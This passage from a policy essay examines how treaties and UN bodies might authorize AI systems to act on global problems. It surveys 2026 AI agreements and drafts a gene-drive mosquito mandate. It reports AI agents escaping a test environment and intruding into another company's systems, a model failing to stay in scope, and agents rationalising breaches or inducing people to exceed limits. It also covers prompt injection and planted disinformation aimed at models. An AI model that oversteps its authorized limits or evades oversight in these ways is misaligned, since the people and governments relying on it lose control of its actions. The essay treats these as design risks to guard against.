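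Parliaments could vote on each renewal of their country's part in an AI mandate. German law already requires a parliamentary vote to send armed forces abroad. The government must tell the Bundestag, the lower house, the mission's purpose, area, maximum number of soldiers, duration and expected cost, and members usually approve a mission for a year at a time.

A renewal vote often takes only weeks. It would suit software repair well, since the system could skip the machines of any country whose parliament refused. It would be of little use after the release of a self-sustaining gene drive. Cooling the planet is dangerous to stop abruptly, so parliaments would have to choose between continuing it and a slow reduction agreed in advance.

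The German constitutional court addressed a related problem in its 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty, which allowed governments to change some of the EU's rules later without a new treaty. The court accepted the treaty but held up ratification until the legislature had passed a law giving itself a larger say before German ministers could agree to such changes. A similar rule would partly fix the problem with advance consent in treaties like the Montreal Protocol by requiring each government to get its parliament's approval before voting for an adjustment. The procedure would be slower, and a country whose parliament objected could still be outvoted and bound by the adjustment.

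Campaigners for a UN parliamentary assembly want a body that represents citizens more directly. The General Assembly could probably create one as an advisory body under Article 22 of the Charter, without amending it. Its first members could come from national parliaments, with direct elections later. The European Parliament, for example, first met in 1952 as an assembly of national parliamentarians, held its first direct elections in 1979 and gained most of its lawmaking power after that. A world assembly would probably take longer to develop.

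Unfree elections would also be a problem for the assembly. If seats were proportional to population, about three quarters would go to countries that V-Dem classes as autocracies, and rulers would choose many of those members. Organizers could seat only members who had won free elections, but most people would then have no representative. Even so, an advisory assembly could question an operator in public and demand documents, which few citizens can do now. Those powers would be worth having even before the assembly had a vote on mandates.

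### What a government's consent does establish

Even when a government's consent to a treaty does not count as its people's authorization, it changes the legal position between states. If Ghana agrees to a release, other governments and the WHO do not violate its sovereignty by carrying it out within the agreed terms, and Ghana cannot later demand reparation as if the release had been forced on it. Consent also makes a particular government responsible for the decision, so Ghanaians can ask their ministers why they signed and vote them out if the answer is poor. Under Article 102 of the UN Charter, members must register their treaties with the Secretariat, which publishes them, so people can usually find out what their governments agreed to.

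Requiring consent also protects people who did not choose their government. Without this requirement, a powerful country could claim to know what the people of a weaker one really wanted, and act on that claim. An unelected government's signature is poor evidence of what its people want, but a foreign operator's opinion is usually worse. Van-Rooyen concludes that state consent, though not sufficient, may be necessary for the part of international law that organizes cooperation, as opposed to the part that lets states coexist. A mandate for an AI system would belong to the law of cooperation.

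A state's consent does not cancel its citizens' own claims. If the releases harmed the farmer near Tamale, she would have no reason to accept the loss without compensation just because Ghana had signed the treaty. A treaty could try to remove her right to claim compensation, but a government that agreed to such a clause would probably be passing on more authority than its voters had given it.

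## Agreements on AI so far limit it and do not commission it

As of early December 2026, no treaty or UN body seems to have authorized an AI system to act on a global problem, so no government has yet had the chance to sign away its citizens' claims under such a mandate. An authorization would most likely appear in the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the General Assembly's resolutions, the records of the Security Council, the declarations of the autumn 2026 summits, or the agreements between the United States and China, and none of these appears to contain one. Two ministries could have signed an agreement that nobody reported, but an agreement to release insects or enter foreign computers would be hard to keep secret.

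### What states have agreed

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It does not require parties to use AI, but they must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, give affected people a way to complain, and consider banning uses they judge incompatible with those values. Each party chooses how to deal with private companies and may exempt activities that protect its national security.

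In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other participants, and confined both to non-military AI. The panel's 40 experts summarize research without prescribing policy, and the Dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs instead of a negotiated text. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Their attendance widens participation, but governments that joined their first discussion in July are not ready to judge a mandate by December.

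The Security Council met on 23 September to discuss the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI. Ambassadors heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and from Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the incident behind the meeting, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems, taking about 17,600 actions over five days. Bengio told the Council that AI agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". A system that repaired software worldwide would also enter machines without their owners' agreement, so the legal difference between it and OpenAI's agents would depend largely on whether someone had the authority to permit it.

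On 24 November the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Guterres asked governments to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also repeated his call for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. No resolution seems to have followed either meeting, and the Council has apparently never found that AI threatens the peace, as it found that Ebola did.

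Leaders also issued three declarations that autumn. Norway and Finland published the first on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls on companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they release a model, and on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The call is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among its first signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

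At a meeting in Paris on 9 November, governments and AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). French President Emmanuel Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market. If enough governments adopted that rule, it would pressure companies much as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions pressured states.

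The third declaration came from Bridgetown, the capital of Barbados, on 23 November. Guterres and the prime minister, Mia Mottley, called on UN members to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. Guterres wants the framework within a year, though he leaves office at the end of December. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said beforehand that "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Countries would use the framework to build their own safety institutions. The German newspaper Berliner Zeitung called the declaration a political appeal without firm funding and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

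The United States and China made a bilateral agreement in September to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", its preferred name for AI. Neither quoted passage defines an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end of the channel.

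Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only of major operations, which would leave smaller strikes to AI. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more broadly that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Without a joint text, it is unclear exactly what either side accepted. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December.

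| Agreement or declaration | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI | Binds states that ratify it, once in force |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Evidence and discussion, non-military AI only | No obligations on how states use AI |
| Norway–Finland call (September 2026) | Testing, incident reports, a possible verification body | None |
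| US–China dialogue and channel (September 2026) | Exchange of views, communication about incidents | Political commitment |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Testing and shared warnings | Voluntary pledge |
| Bridgetown call (November 2026) | Talks on a risk framework, investment in poorer countries | None |

### The American and Chinese positions

Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, or anything that would "control and stifle" it, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He also said that AI had some bad elements and needed careful management. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The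 General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

This position seems to rule out an American-backed UN regulator, but perhaps not a UN mandate for an AI system. Regulation would restrict American companies, whereas one of them might be hired under a mandate. The same administration sponsored the Security Council resolution that gave authority in Gaza to a board chaired by Trump. It could plausibly support a software-repair mandate if an American operator ran the system and other states had little power to direct it. The administration also cooperates on AI with governments it chooses. On 15 November it signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains with nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations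 at APEC Meeting*.

China presents itself as a supporter of international governance. In the summer of 2026 Xi called for more laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. The government used its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, to support discussion within the UN of an international institution to govern AI. It also asked countries that supply AI to others to respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters.

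If China means what it says, it would want a mandate to depend on each host government's consent. That would suit software repair but would not help with cooling the planet. China has also given up little so far by supporting governance. Berliner Zeitung cites an article in which Gill and Renata Dwan note that neither China nor the United States backed earlier central initiatives on AI safety. Each government can therefore refuse to be the first to accept inspection and blame the other.

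### Treaty proposals that restrict development

In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed proposals for international agreements on AI safety and put forward their own, a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold, would have to accept audits of the model, their information security and the way they run their organization. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The treaty would not authorize the institutes to deploy AI systems.

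*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would go much further. The institute is an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligent AI. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Each party would promise not to develop it or permit work that materially advances towards it. States that refused to join could not own chips that might lead to superintelligence.

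The draft controls the computing power that an unmonitored developer can use. A group of AI chips would come under monitoring if it had more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Sixteen H100s can perform up to about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so a training run of N operations would take at least

N / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) seconds

Researchers outside OpenAI estimate that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At that rate, the training would have taken about 40 years. The limit works less well if developers find ways to train capable models with far less computation. The drafters allow for the limits to change over time.

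Parts of the draft could be useful in a mandate. A new agency would have a 15-member council, with seats for the Security Council's five permanent members but no veto for them. The agency's head could change certain technical limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. Each change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, so a government could not extend an emergency measure by blocking a vote to end it.

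The agency would authorize some AI development, but only as an exception to the ban. The one provision that comes close to commissioning action requires each party to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop states outside the treaty from developing superintelligence. The drafters argue that a single superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. If they are right, the case for acting against an outsider is much stronger than in any of the three examples, but a treaty still cannot take away an outsider's rights without its consent. The draft also lets members voluntarily fund help for countries with beneficial uses of safe AI, but it does not commission a programme such as one to eliminate malaria.

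Neither proposal is likely to be adopted soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Governments have been slow to agree even on narrower limits, and just before the Bridgetown summit they extended their Geneva talks on autonomous weapons to 2028.

### The nearest things to a commission

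UN agencies already use AI for more than the drought and disease forecasts described earlier. The World Health Organization operates Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, which scans news and other public material for signs of outbreaks. The organization preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty uses a machine-learning program called NET-VISA to help its analysts identify seismic events that might be explosions. Staff examine what these programs find, and governments decide what to do. No agency needs a special mandate to run these programs, because they do nothing that would otherwise be unlawful.

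Emergency aid provides a closer precedent. UN agencies had agreed in advance on the area and budget for flood aid in Bangladesh and on the forecast threshold that would trigger it. When a forecast passed that threshold in July 2020, it in effect started the operation. A UN emergency fund released about five million dollars, and agencies began sending help to households before the worst of the flooding. The forecast came from a model of rivers and rainfall, but an AI system could fill the same role. The arrangement worked because Bangladesh welcomed the help, and a false alarm would only have given some families money they did not urgently need. If a similar trigger released gene-drive mosquitoes, the effects of a false alarm would be permanent.

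In January 2013 the Security Council accepted a new technology for peacekeeping when its president told the Secretary-General that members had noted his plan to use unarmed surveillance drones in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Members treated the plan as a case-by-case trial that would not settle the wider legal questions. Rwanda, a neighbour and then a Council member, had been wary of drones near its border. The mission began flying the drones that December. They supported an operation that already had a mandate and the host government's consent. AI systems may enter UN operations the same way, as equipment for an existing mission, perhaps without any vote on how much autonomy they have.

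The UN has some internal protection against that. In 2022 the heads of its agencies endorsed principles on the ethical use of AI, under which staff should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to AI systems. This would restrict a UN operator more than a national one. Choosing which hospital's computers to restart, or which village receives mosquitoes, could sometimes be a life-and-death decision, so the agencies would have to specify which decisions need human approval.

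Benefit-sharing agreements would give countries more access to AI. At Bridgetown, Guterres promoted a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. The fund has an initial target of about three billion dollars but no named donors. Participants suggested regional pools of the processors that run AI models, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A UN-backed network already links 27 training and research centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). These plans would help Ghana build or test its own malaria model, but they would not give any AI system permission to release insects.

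Jointly run projects have similar limits. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, France and other supporters launched Current AI, a partnership to fund open data and tools for public purposes, with 400 million dollars in initial commitments. National AI safety institutes have tested models together since 2024. Some researchers want governments to build advanced AI in a single international laboratory, often citing CERN, the physics centre near Geneva. Such a laboratory might be a better operator than a company, since several states would own the system and could examine it. Owning the system would not give them the right to use it everywhere, though, and states outside the laboratory would still need to agree to any action that affected them.

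### Whether limits lead to action

Some hope that states will agree on limits first, learn to inspect each other's systems, and then trust a shared system to act. Something like this happened after the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union had accepted inspections under their missile treaties, and from the early 1990s the United States paid to dismantle weapons in former Soviet countries, with American contractors working on sites that had recently been closed to them. The arrangement still depended on consent, and the main agreement with Russia ended in 2013 when Russia did not want to extend it.

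In other cases, states cooperated before they agreed to limits. They set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, largely to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology, eleven years before they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. The Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox in 1958, and the intensified campaign began in 1967 with Soviet vaccine and American money and staff, five years before states agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972. So rivals can act together without first limiting each other, at least when every government can see the benefit and keeps control of what happens on its own territory. Mosquito programmes and software repair could meet both conditions, but planetary cooling cannot meet the second.

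The limits now under discussion would still help with parts of a mandate. Suppose an American company's system began repairing hospital computers in China. Chinese officials would see foreign software entering their networks and might reasonably suspect an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, raises this problem about stray AI agents, since it is unclear how either government could reassure the other. An incident channel would let Washington explain what was happening, and an agreed definition of an incident would make clear which entries needed permission. Explaining an entry afterwards would not be the same as getting consent, but after using the channel for a few years, the two governments would find it easier to ask beforehand.

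Limits could also rule out some mandates. The Norway–Finland call and Xi's statements both include a demand that AI remain under human control. If that means a person must approve each action, a system making thousands of repairs an hour could not operate. If it means people set the bounds and can stop the system, a mandate for software repair could comply. People would have to exercise control over a self-sustaining gene drive before its release. Governments that write "human control" into an agreement without choosing between these meanings may later disagree about whether a mandate breaches it.

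On a more pessimistic reading, governments have gone about as far as they are willing to go. They have kept to voluntary pledges and dialogues, and the two countries with the most advanced AI have avoided the larger declarations. This is good evidence that binding limits are unlikely soon. It is weaker evidence that governments won't authorize AI to act on global problems, because a state that rejects inspection of its own companies may still be willing to send their systems abroad. Governments could then mandate AI action before they have the means to check it.

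That order would be worst for the countries with the least capacity. Gill, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, said that high-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Mottley said at Bridgetown that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and that this had to be a condition of the sale. For software repair, a small state could sensibly demand this without waiting for a treaty. But someone in the country has to notice a failure before the government can use the switch, so the incident teams ought to come before the mandate.

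## Writing a mandate that an AI system could follow

Even if a government could notice a failure and cut off a foreign AI system, it would still have to agree with other governments on what the system may do. *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, contains the most detailed proposal for tying AI systems to an agreed text. Under this proposal, a state's AI agents would carry out the state's instructions except where that would breach a designated treaty.

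Maas and Olasunkanmi adapt a proposal for domestic law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal methods, and that the law should place duties directly on the agents. In Maas and Olasunkanmi's more modest version, only states would have duties under the treaties, and the treaty text would work as a built-in limit on what the agents do.

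### Why a state would limit its own agents

Suppose two states agree to stay out of each other's power grids. One state's AI agent, which has orders to collect intelligence, enters the other's grid because that is the quickest way to get it. The other state cannot tell whether anyone ordered the intrusion and will probably assume that someone did.

Human officials provide some protection against this, because they may refuse an order, leak it to the press or fear prosecution. An agent built only for loyalty would have none of these reasons to hold back. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which people behaved less honestly when they delegated tasks to machines, and machine agents complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did. A government that meant to keep its promise would therefore have trouble proving it. If it built its agents to refuse breaches, other states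 would have less to fear from a rogue minister or an overeager agent, and might need access to fewer of its secrets.

Other states would still have to verify that the government used the treaty-following version everywhere and was not running an unrestricted one in a hidden data centre. The proposal's suggested checks include comparing the model in use with an approved version, monitoring data centres' energy use, and having a certified outside agent audit samples of the legal judgments. Governments that refuse inspection of their AI companies today would probably resist these checks too, and without them the commitment would not be very credible.

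### How an agent would apply a treaty

In the version that Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, the agent writes out its reasoning before it accepts a goal or takes an action, and goes through roughly these steps:

1. It looks for ways in which the goal or the plan might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works out the plausible readings.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other law or a tribunal's rulings and ranks the readings.
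4. It judges whether the risk of a breach is within an acceptable limit.
5. It refuses if the risk is too high, and otherwise proceeds.

The fourth step needs a numerical limit on risk, and a treaty should set one for the yearly total as well as for each decision, because small risks add up. If a mosquito programme made 2,000 release decisions a year and accepted a 0.1 per cent risk of breach in each, the chance of at least one breach that year would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent.

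For the second and third steps, the agent could use the rules human lawyers use. Under Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter gives words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also considers the parties' later agreements and practice, and may consult the negotiating records if the meaning is still unclear.

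There is some evidence that AI systems can do this. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law for students. The arguments received average to superior scores, but the judges found them weak on substantive analysis. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary law but then reached their answers by a general search of the literature. *Mind The Gap* says the proposal has a technical gap because it assumes that an agent can reflect on whether an action is legal and decide to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi concede that today's agents are too unreliable to use this way. They also warn that a skilled enough agent might justify a breach so well that its supervisors could not find the flaw.

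States could instead write their own rules of interpretation, since Article 31(4) of the Vienna Convention lets parties give a term a special meaning. They could also set up a tribunal whose rulings the agents must follow. It could rule on hypothetical cases before any agent meets a real one. A tribunal seems the better choice for a mandate because it keeps the final say with people the parties have appointed.

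### When the text permits or requires action

Maas and Olasunkanmi's proposal mostly concerns refusal. They say that a treaty could "constrain—or compel" an agent, and give the example of a treaty that requires regular transfers of resources or technology to other states, but they say much less about how an agent should interpret a duty to act.

Under a treaty that only sets limits, an AI agent may do anything that its instructions cover and the treaty does not forbid. Under a mandate, the action must also be one that the mandate permits. An instructed action that the text does not mention is therefore allowed under a limiting treaty but not under a mandate.

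| Situation | Under a limiting treaty | Under a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| The text does not mention an action | The agent may do it | The agent may not do it |
| The meaning is doubtful | Refusing is usually safe | Refusing is lawful but may leave people without help |
| The agent reads the text by its purpose | The limit usually becomes stricter | The permission may become wider |
| The text expires | The agent is free to act | The agent must stop |

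The third row is the most dangerous. Under the principle of effectiveness, international lawyers prefer a reading that lets a treaty achieve its aims. This favours caution if the aim is to keep agents out of power grids, but if the aim is to eliminate malaria, it favours whatever eliminates more malaria. Participants at a 2025 meeting asked whether law-following agents should follow a law's words or its purpose (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). A mandate could reasonably use both. The system would read its permissions by their words and its limits by their purpose, so that doubt always reduced what it could do.

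That rule would cause some tiresome interruptions. Ghana has often split its administrative districts, and a system that read its permissions literally would have to stop releasing mosquitoes in a new district until someone updated the list. A delay of a few weeks is reasonable if it prevents the system from expanding its own territory by reinterpreting its permissions.

If a mandate also required the AI system to act, refusing would no longer be a safe option, because it could breach the mandate. Any duty to act should therefore fall on the operator, whose staff can explain a failure and lose their jobs over it.

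### A mandate for releasing mosquitoes

In the mosquito example, suppose that several West African governments, including Ghana's, are the authorizing body and the World Health Organization is the operator. The draft below covers only a gene drive designed to fade after some generations. With a self-sustaining drive, clauses 5, 6 and 10 would provide for a stop that nobody could carry out. The numbers are illustrative, and the parties' scientists would have to set the real ones.

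1. Purpose. The operator may release modified mosquitoes only to reduce malaria in the districts listed in the annex.
2. Permitted means. The AI system may choose sites, dates and numbers for one listed strain of *Anopheles gambiae*, up to 50,000 insects per site per week. It may not take any other action, or induce anyone else to take it.
3. Territory. The operator may release only in listed districts, and only where independent scientists expect the drive to stay below one mosquito in a thousand in any state that has not consented.
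4. Consent. Each host state consents separately through its parliament, after the communities in each district have had a chance to refuse. Silence is not consent.
5. Stopping conditions. The system stops releases if traps find the drive in a species outside the annex or above the limit in clause 3, if malaria cases exceed the forecast range for two months, or if it loses contact with the inspectors for three days. Only people may restart it.
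6. Expiry. Permission ends after three years in any host state whose parliament has not renewed it. The operator must continue monitoring, and supplying bed nets and medicines, for five years after the last release.
7. Reporting. The operator publishes the place, number and reason for every release within a week, and tells the parties within a day if a stopping condition occurs. It reports to the governing body, in which each host state has one vote, every six months.
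8. Inspection. An independent inspectorate runs its own traps and laboratory, and may examine the AI system and its logs. It employs nobody from the operator or the system's developer.
9. Compensation. The parties pay into a fund before the first release. Residents who suffer a listed harm in a listed district do not have to prove fault or causation. The operator waives its legal immunity for these claims.
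10. Revocation. A host state may end releases on its own territory at any time without giving reasons. A simple majority of the governing body may end the programme, and the inspectorate may suspend it for thirty days. Adding districts, strains or larger numbers takes a two-thirds majority and the consent of the states concerned.

Clause 3 would probably cause the most trouble. In 2019 researchers who had caught insects from balloons over Mali estimated that malaria mosquitoes could travel up to 300 kilometres in a night on the wind. The farmer near Tamale lives less than 200 kilometres from Burkina Faso, whose government has already stopped one research programme. If it refused again, the scientists might have to rule out releases across much of northern Ghana, even if Ghana fully agreed. That is why the clause makes independent scientists, not the AI system, responsible for predicting the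 spread.

Clause 10 lets each state stop the programme only within its own territory, because letting any state stop the whole programme would cause too many mistaken halts. If twelve states had that power, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance a year of using it in error, the chance of at least one mistaken halt would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent a year. But if one host state withdraws, clause 3 immediately protects it as a state that has not consented, so releases near its border in neighbouring states may have to end too.

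### "All necessary means"

Replacing clause 2 with the Security Council's usual phrase, "all necessary means", would make the draft shorter and much easier to negotiate. But governments that relied on such language in Libya disagreed about how far it went, even though they shared a background of diplomatic practice. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that instructions and authority are often ambiguous, so AI agents, like human ones, must interpret them and use discretion.

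An AI system could misread the phrase by counting as necessary whatever reduced malaria. It might track villagers' phones if they kept removing traps, reuse an old approval if a ministry was slow to approve a site, or release the insects upwind of the border if a neighbouring state refused them. Each step would serve the mandate's purpose, and a system could take it without any hostile aim.

The system could instead follow the Vienna Convention's instruction to consider context and practice. Since 1990 the Council's phrase has usually meant armed force, so the system might conclude that the mosquito programme could use it. Any lawyer would call this absurd, and a good system probably would too, but drafters should list the permitted means rather than rely on the system to reject that reading.

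Clause 2 lists the few means the system may use, because a list of forbidden means would inevitably leave some out. It also bans the system from inducing others to do what it may not do itself. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites a warning that fixed restrictions may become less effective as systems improve, because a system may pursue its goal by getting the forbidden action to happen some other way. For example, a system limited to releasing 50,000 insects might persuade a technician to release more.

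Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, supports fixed rules for a programme that releases living insects. It generally recommends good judgment over strict rules, but it calls for rules where errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Such a programme meets all three conditions.

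### When the parties disagree or cannot decide

Suppose the gene drive mutates in the wild, and Ghana says the insects still belong to the listed strain while Togo says they are a new, unapproved organism. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect that each state would want its own agents to favour readings that suit it, as government lawyers do, and they accept small differences between states as a drawback of cooperation. A single system acting for every party could not favour one state's reading in this way, because a reading that favoured Ghana would fail Togo. The system should follow the narrower reading in the territory of the state that holds it, and refer the question to the tribunal.

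A tribunal can also stop working if governments block appointments to it. The United States did this to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. The parties to a mosquito treaty could avoid this by appointing the judges for the whole life of the mandate before releases begin. The judges' rulings could still drift from what governments thought they had signed, but the three-year expiry would let the parties correct that.

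A system that looked for evidence of the parties' practice online could also find forgeries. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe the Pravda network, a group of websites that published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. A state that wanted a wider mandate could similarly publish thousands of forged documents describing a wider practice. The treaty should therefore restrict the system to a signed record that the tribunal keeps.

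Sometimes the mandate's meaning is clear but the governing body cannot agree on a change. For example, mosquitoes may evolve resistance to the drive, which makes the listed strain useless. Governments could prepare for this by agreeing on conditional rules in advance. The annex could include a second tested strain, which the operator may use if inspectors find resistance in more than a tenth of the insects they trap. If that strain also fails and the governments are still deadlocked, releases should end, and the bed nets and medicines should continue. This default is painful because some children would catch malaria during the deadlock, but the alternative is to let the system choose a new organism that no government has approved.

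The right default during a deadlock depends on the action. A software-repair system could keep fixing the flaws already on its list without adding any to it. A system that cools the planet would need to reduce the cooling slowly over decades.

### Telling a genuine order from a false one

An AI system can be fooled about who is giving it orders. *Treaty-Following AI* lists faked credentials and prompt injection as ways this can happen. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads. Digital signatures help with both, because only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature, and anyone can check it. If an instruction to enlarge the programme lacked the required signatures, the system would ignore it, however official it looked.

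Requiring several signatures makes stealing a key much less useful. Suppose an order to add a district needs signatures from five of seven key-holders, including the host governments, the WHO and the inspectorate. If an attacker has an independent 5 per cent chance of stealing each key, the chance of getting at least five is about 6 in a million. The thefts would not be independent if all seven offices bought their security software from the same company, so the treaty should require different suppliers.

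A valid signature does not prove that the signer has a right to the key. After a coup, army officers may control the health ministry and its key. The African Union suspends governments that take power this way, as it did Burkina Faso's in 2022. The mandate could exclude a suspended government's vote from decisions to enlarge the programme. Its order to stop should still count, because obeying a wrongful order usually just delays the programme by some weeks. An attacker could exploit this by forging stop orders, so an unsigned order should lapse after a few days unless the ministry confirms it.

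This asymmetry fits what developers ask of their models. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to undermine appropriately authorized people who act as a check on AI, such as those who order it to stop something, even if Claude is confident in its own reasoning. The constitution also says that if Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or is controlling it without authorization, it should stop helping and become passive, and not start its own campaign against the intruders.

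### Developers' rules and company operators

The World Health Organization would probably rent its AI system from a company, and a company might also operate it. Companies cannot be parties to treaties, and international law generally does not make them liable for harm. Maas and Olasunkanmi leave most questions about private operators open, but suggest that governments could require companies by law to use treaty-following agents, or could accept responsibility for every agent that operates from their territory.

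The company would also bring rules of its own. Semafor, a news site, reported in *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026) that Anthropic's constitution for Claude forbids it to "kill or disempower" humanity. The constitution also directs Claude to prefer cautious options, and to raise concerns or decline a task instead of taking sweeping action on its own initiative. Its criteria for judging whether a use of power is legitimate are a fair process, real checks on the power, and openness by those using it. A published treaty that parliaments had ratified and inspectors could monitor would do well on these criteria, unlike a secret agreement between a president and a company.

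OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, relies more on ranking instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this ranking a chain of command, which determines what the model should do when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Under the version published by OpenAI (2025), the model should generally obey users and developers, except in specified categories of harmful request, and should control its side effects and stay within bounds. For long tasks, it should work within an agreed scope that covers permitted sub-goals, acceptable side effects and a time when it must stop unless the user renews its permission. Those provisions correspond closely to clauses 2 and 6 of the mosquito mandate.

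Neither ranking seems to have a place for a treaty body, so the World Health Organization would count as a customer. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, criticizes Anthropic's constitution for borrowing the authority of public law for a corporate product in which the company keeps the final say. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the law professor Yuval Shany notes that the company's interests generally take precedence over those of its customers, and that the sources of its more specific guidelines are unclear.

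A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how broad wording could affect a mandate. Anthropic had signed a 200-million-dollar contract with the American military on the understanding that nobody would use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to the Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI*. The phrase has the same weakness as "all necessary means", since it leaves the limits to someone else's reading of the law. In this case the company wanted narrower permission than the government did, though with a mosquito programme the government might want the narrower one.

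The treaty could handle both cases by letting a company's rules restrict what the system does but not expand it. If the model refused a release because of its developer's rules, the operator's staff could carry out the task or drop it. The company should also have to tell the inspectors before changing the model, and the inspectors should retest it before it chooses another site. Anthropic says its constitution covers its mainline models and that some specialized models do not fully fit it, so the parties would need to see the rules for the model they would receive.

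### Whether systems stay within their scope

Events in 2026 gave good reason not to rely on an AI system's own restraint. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). About two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

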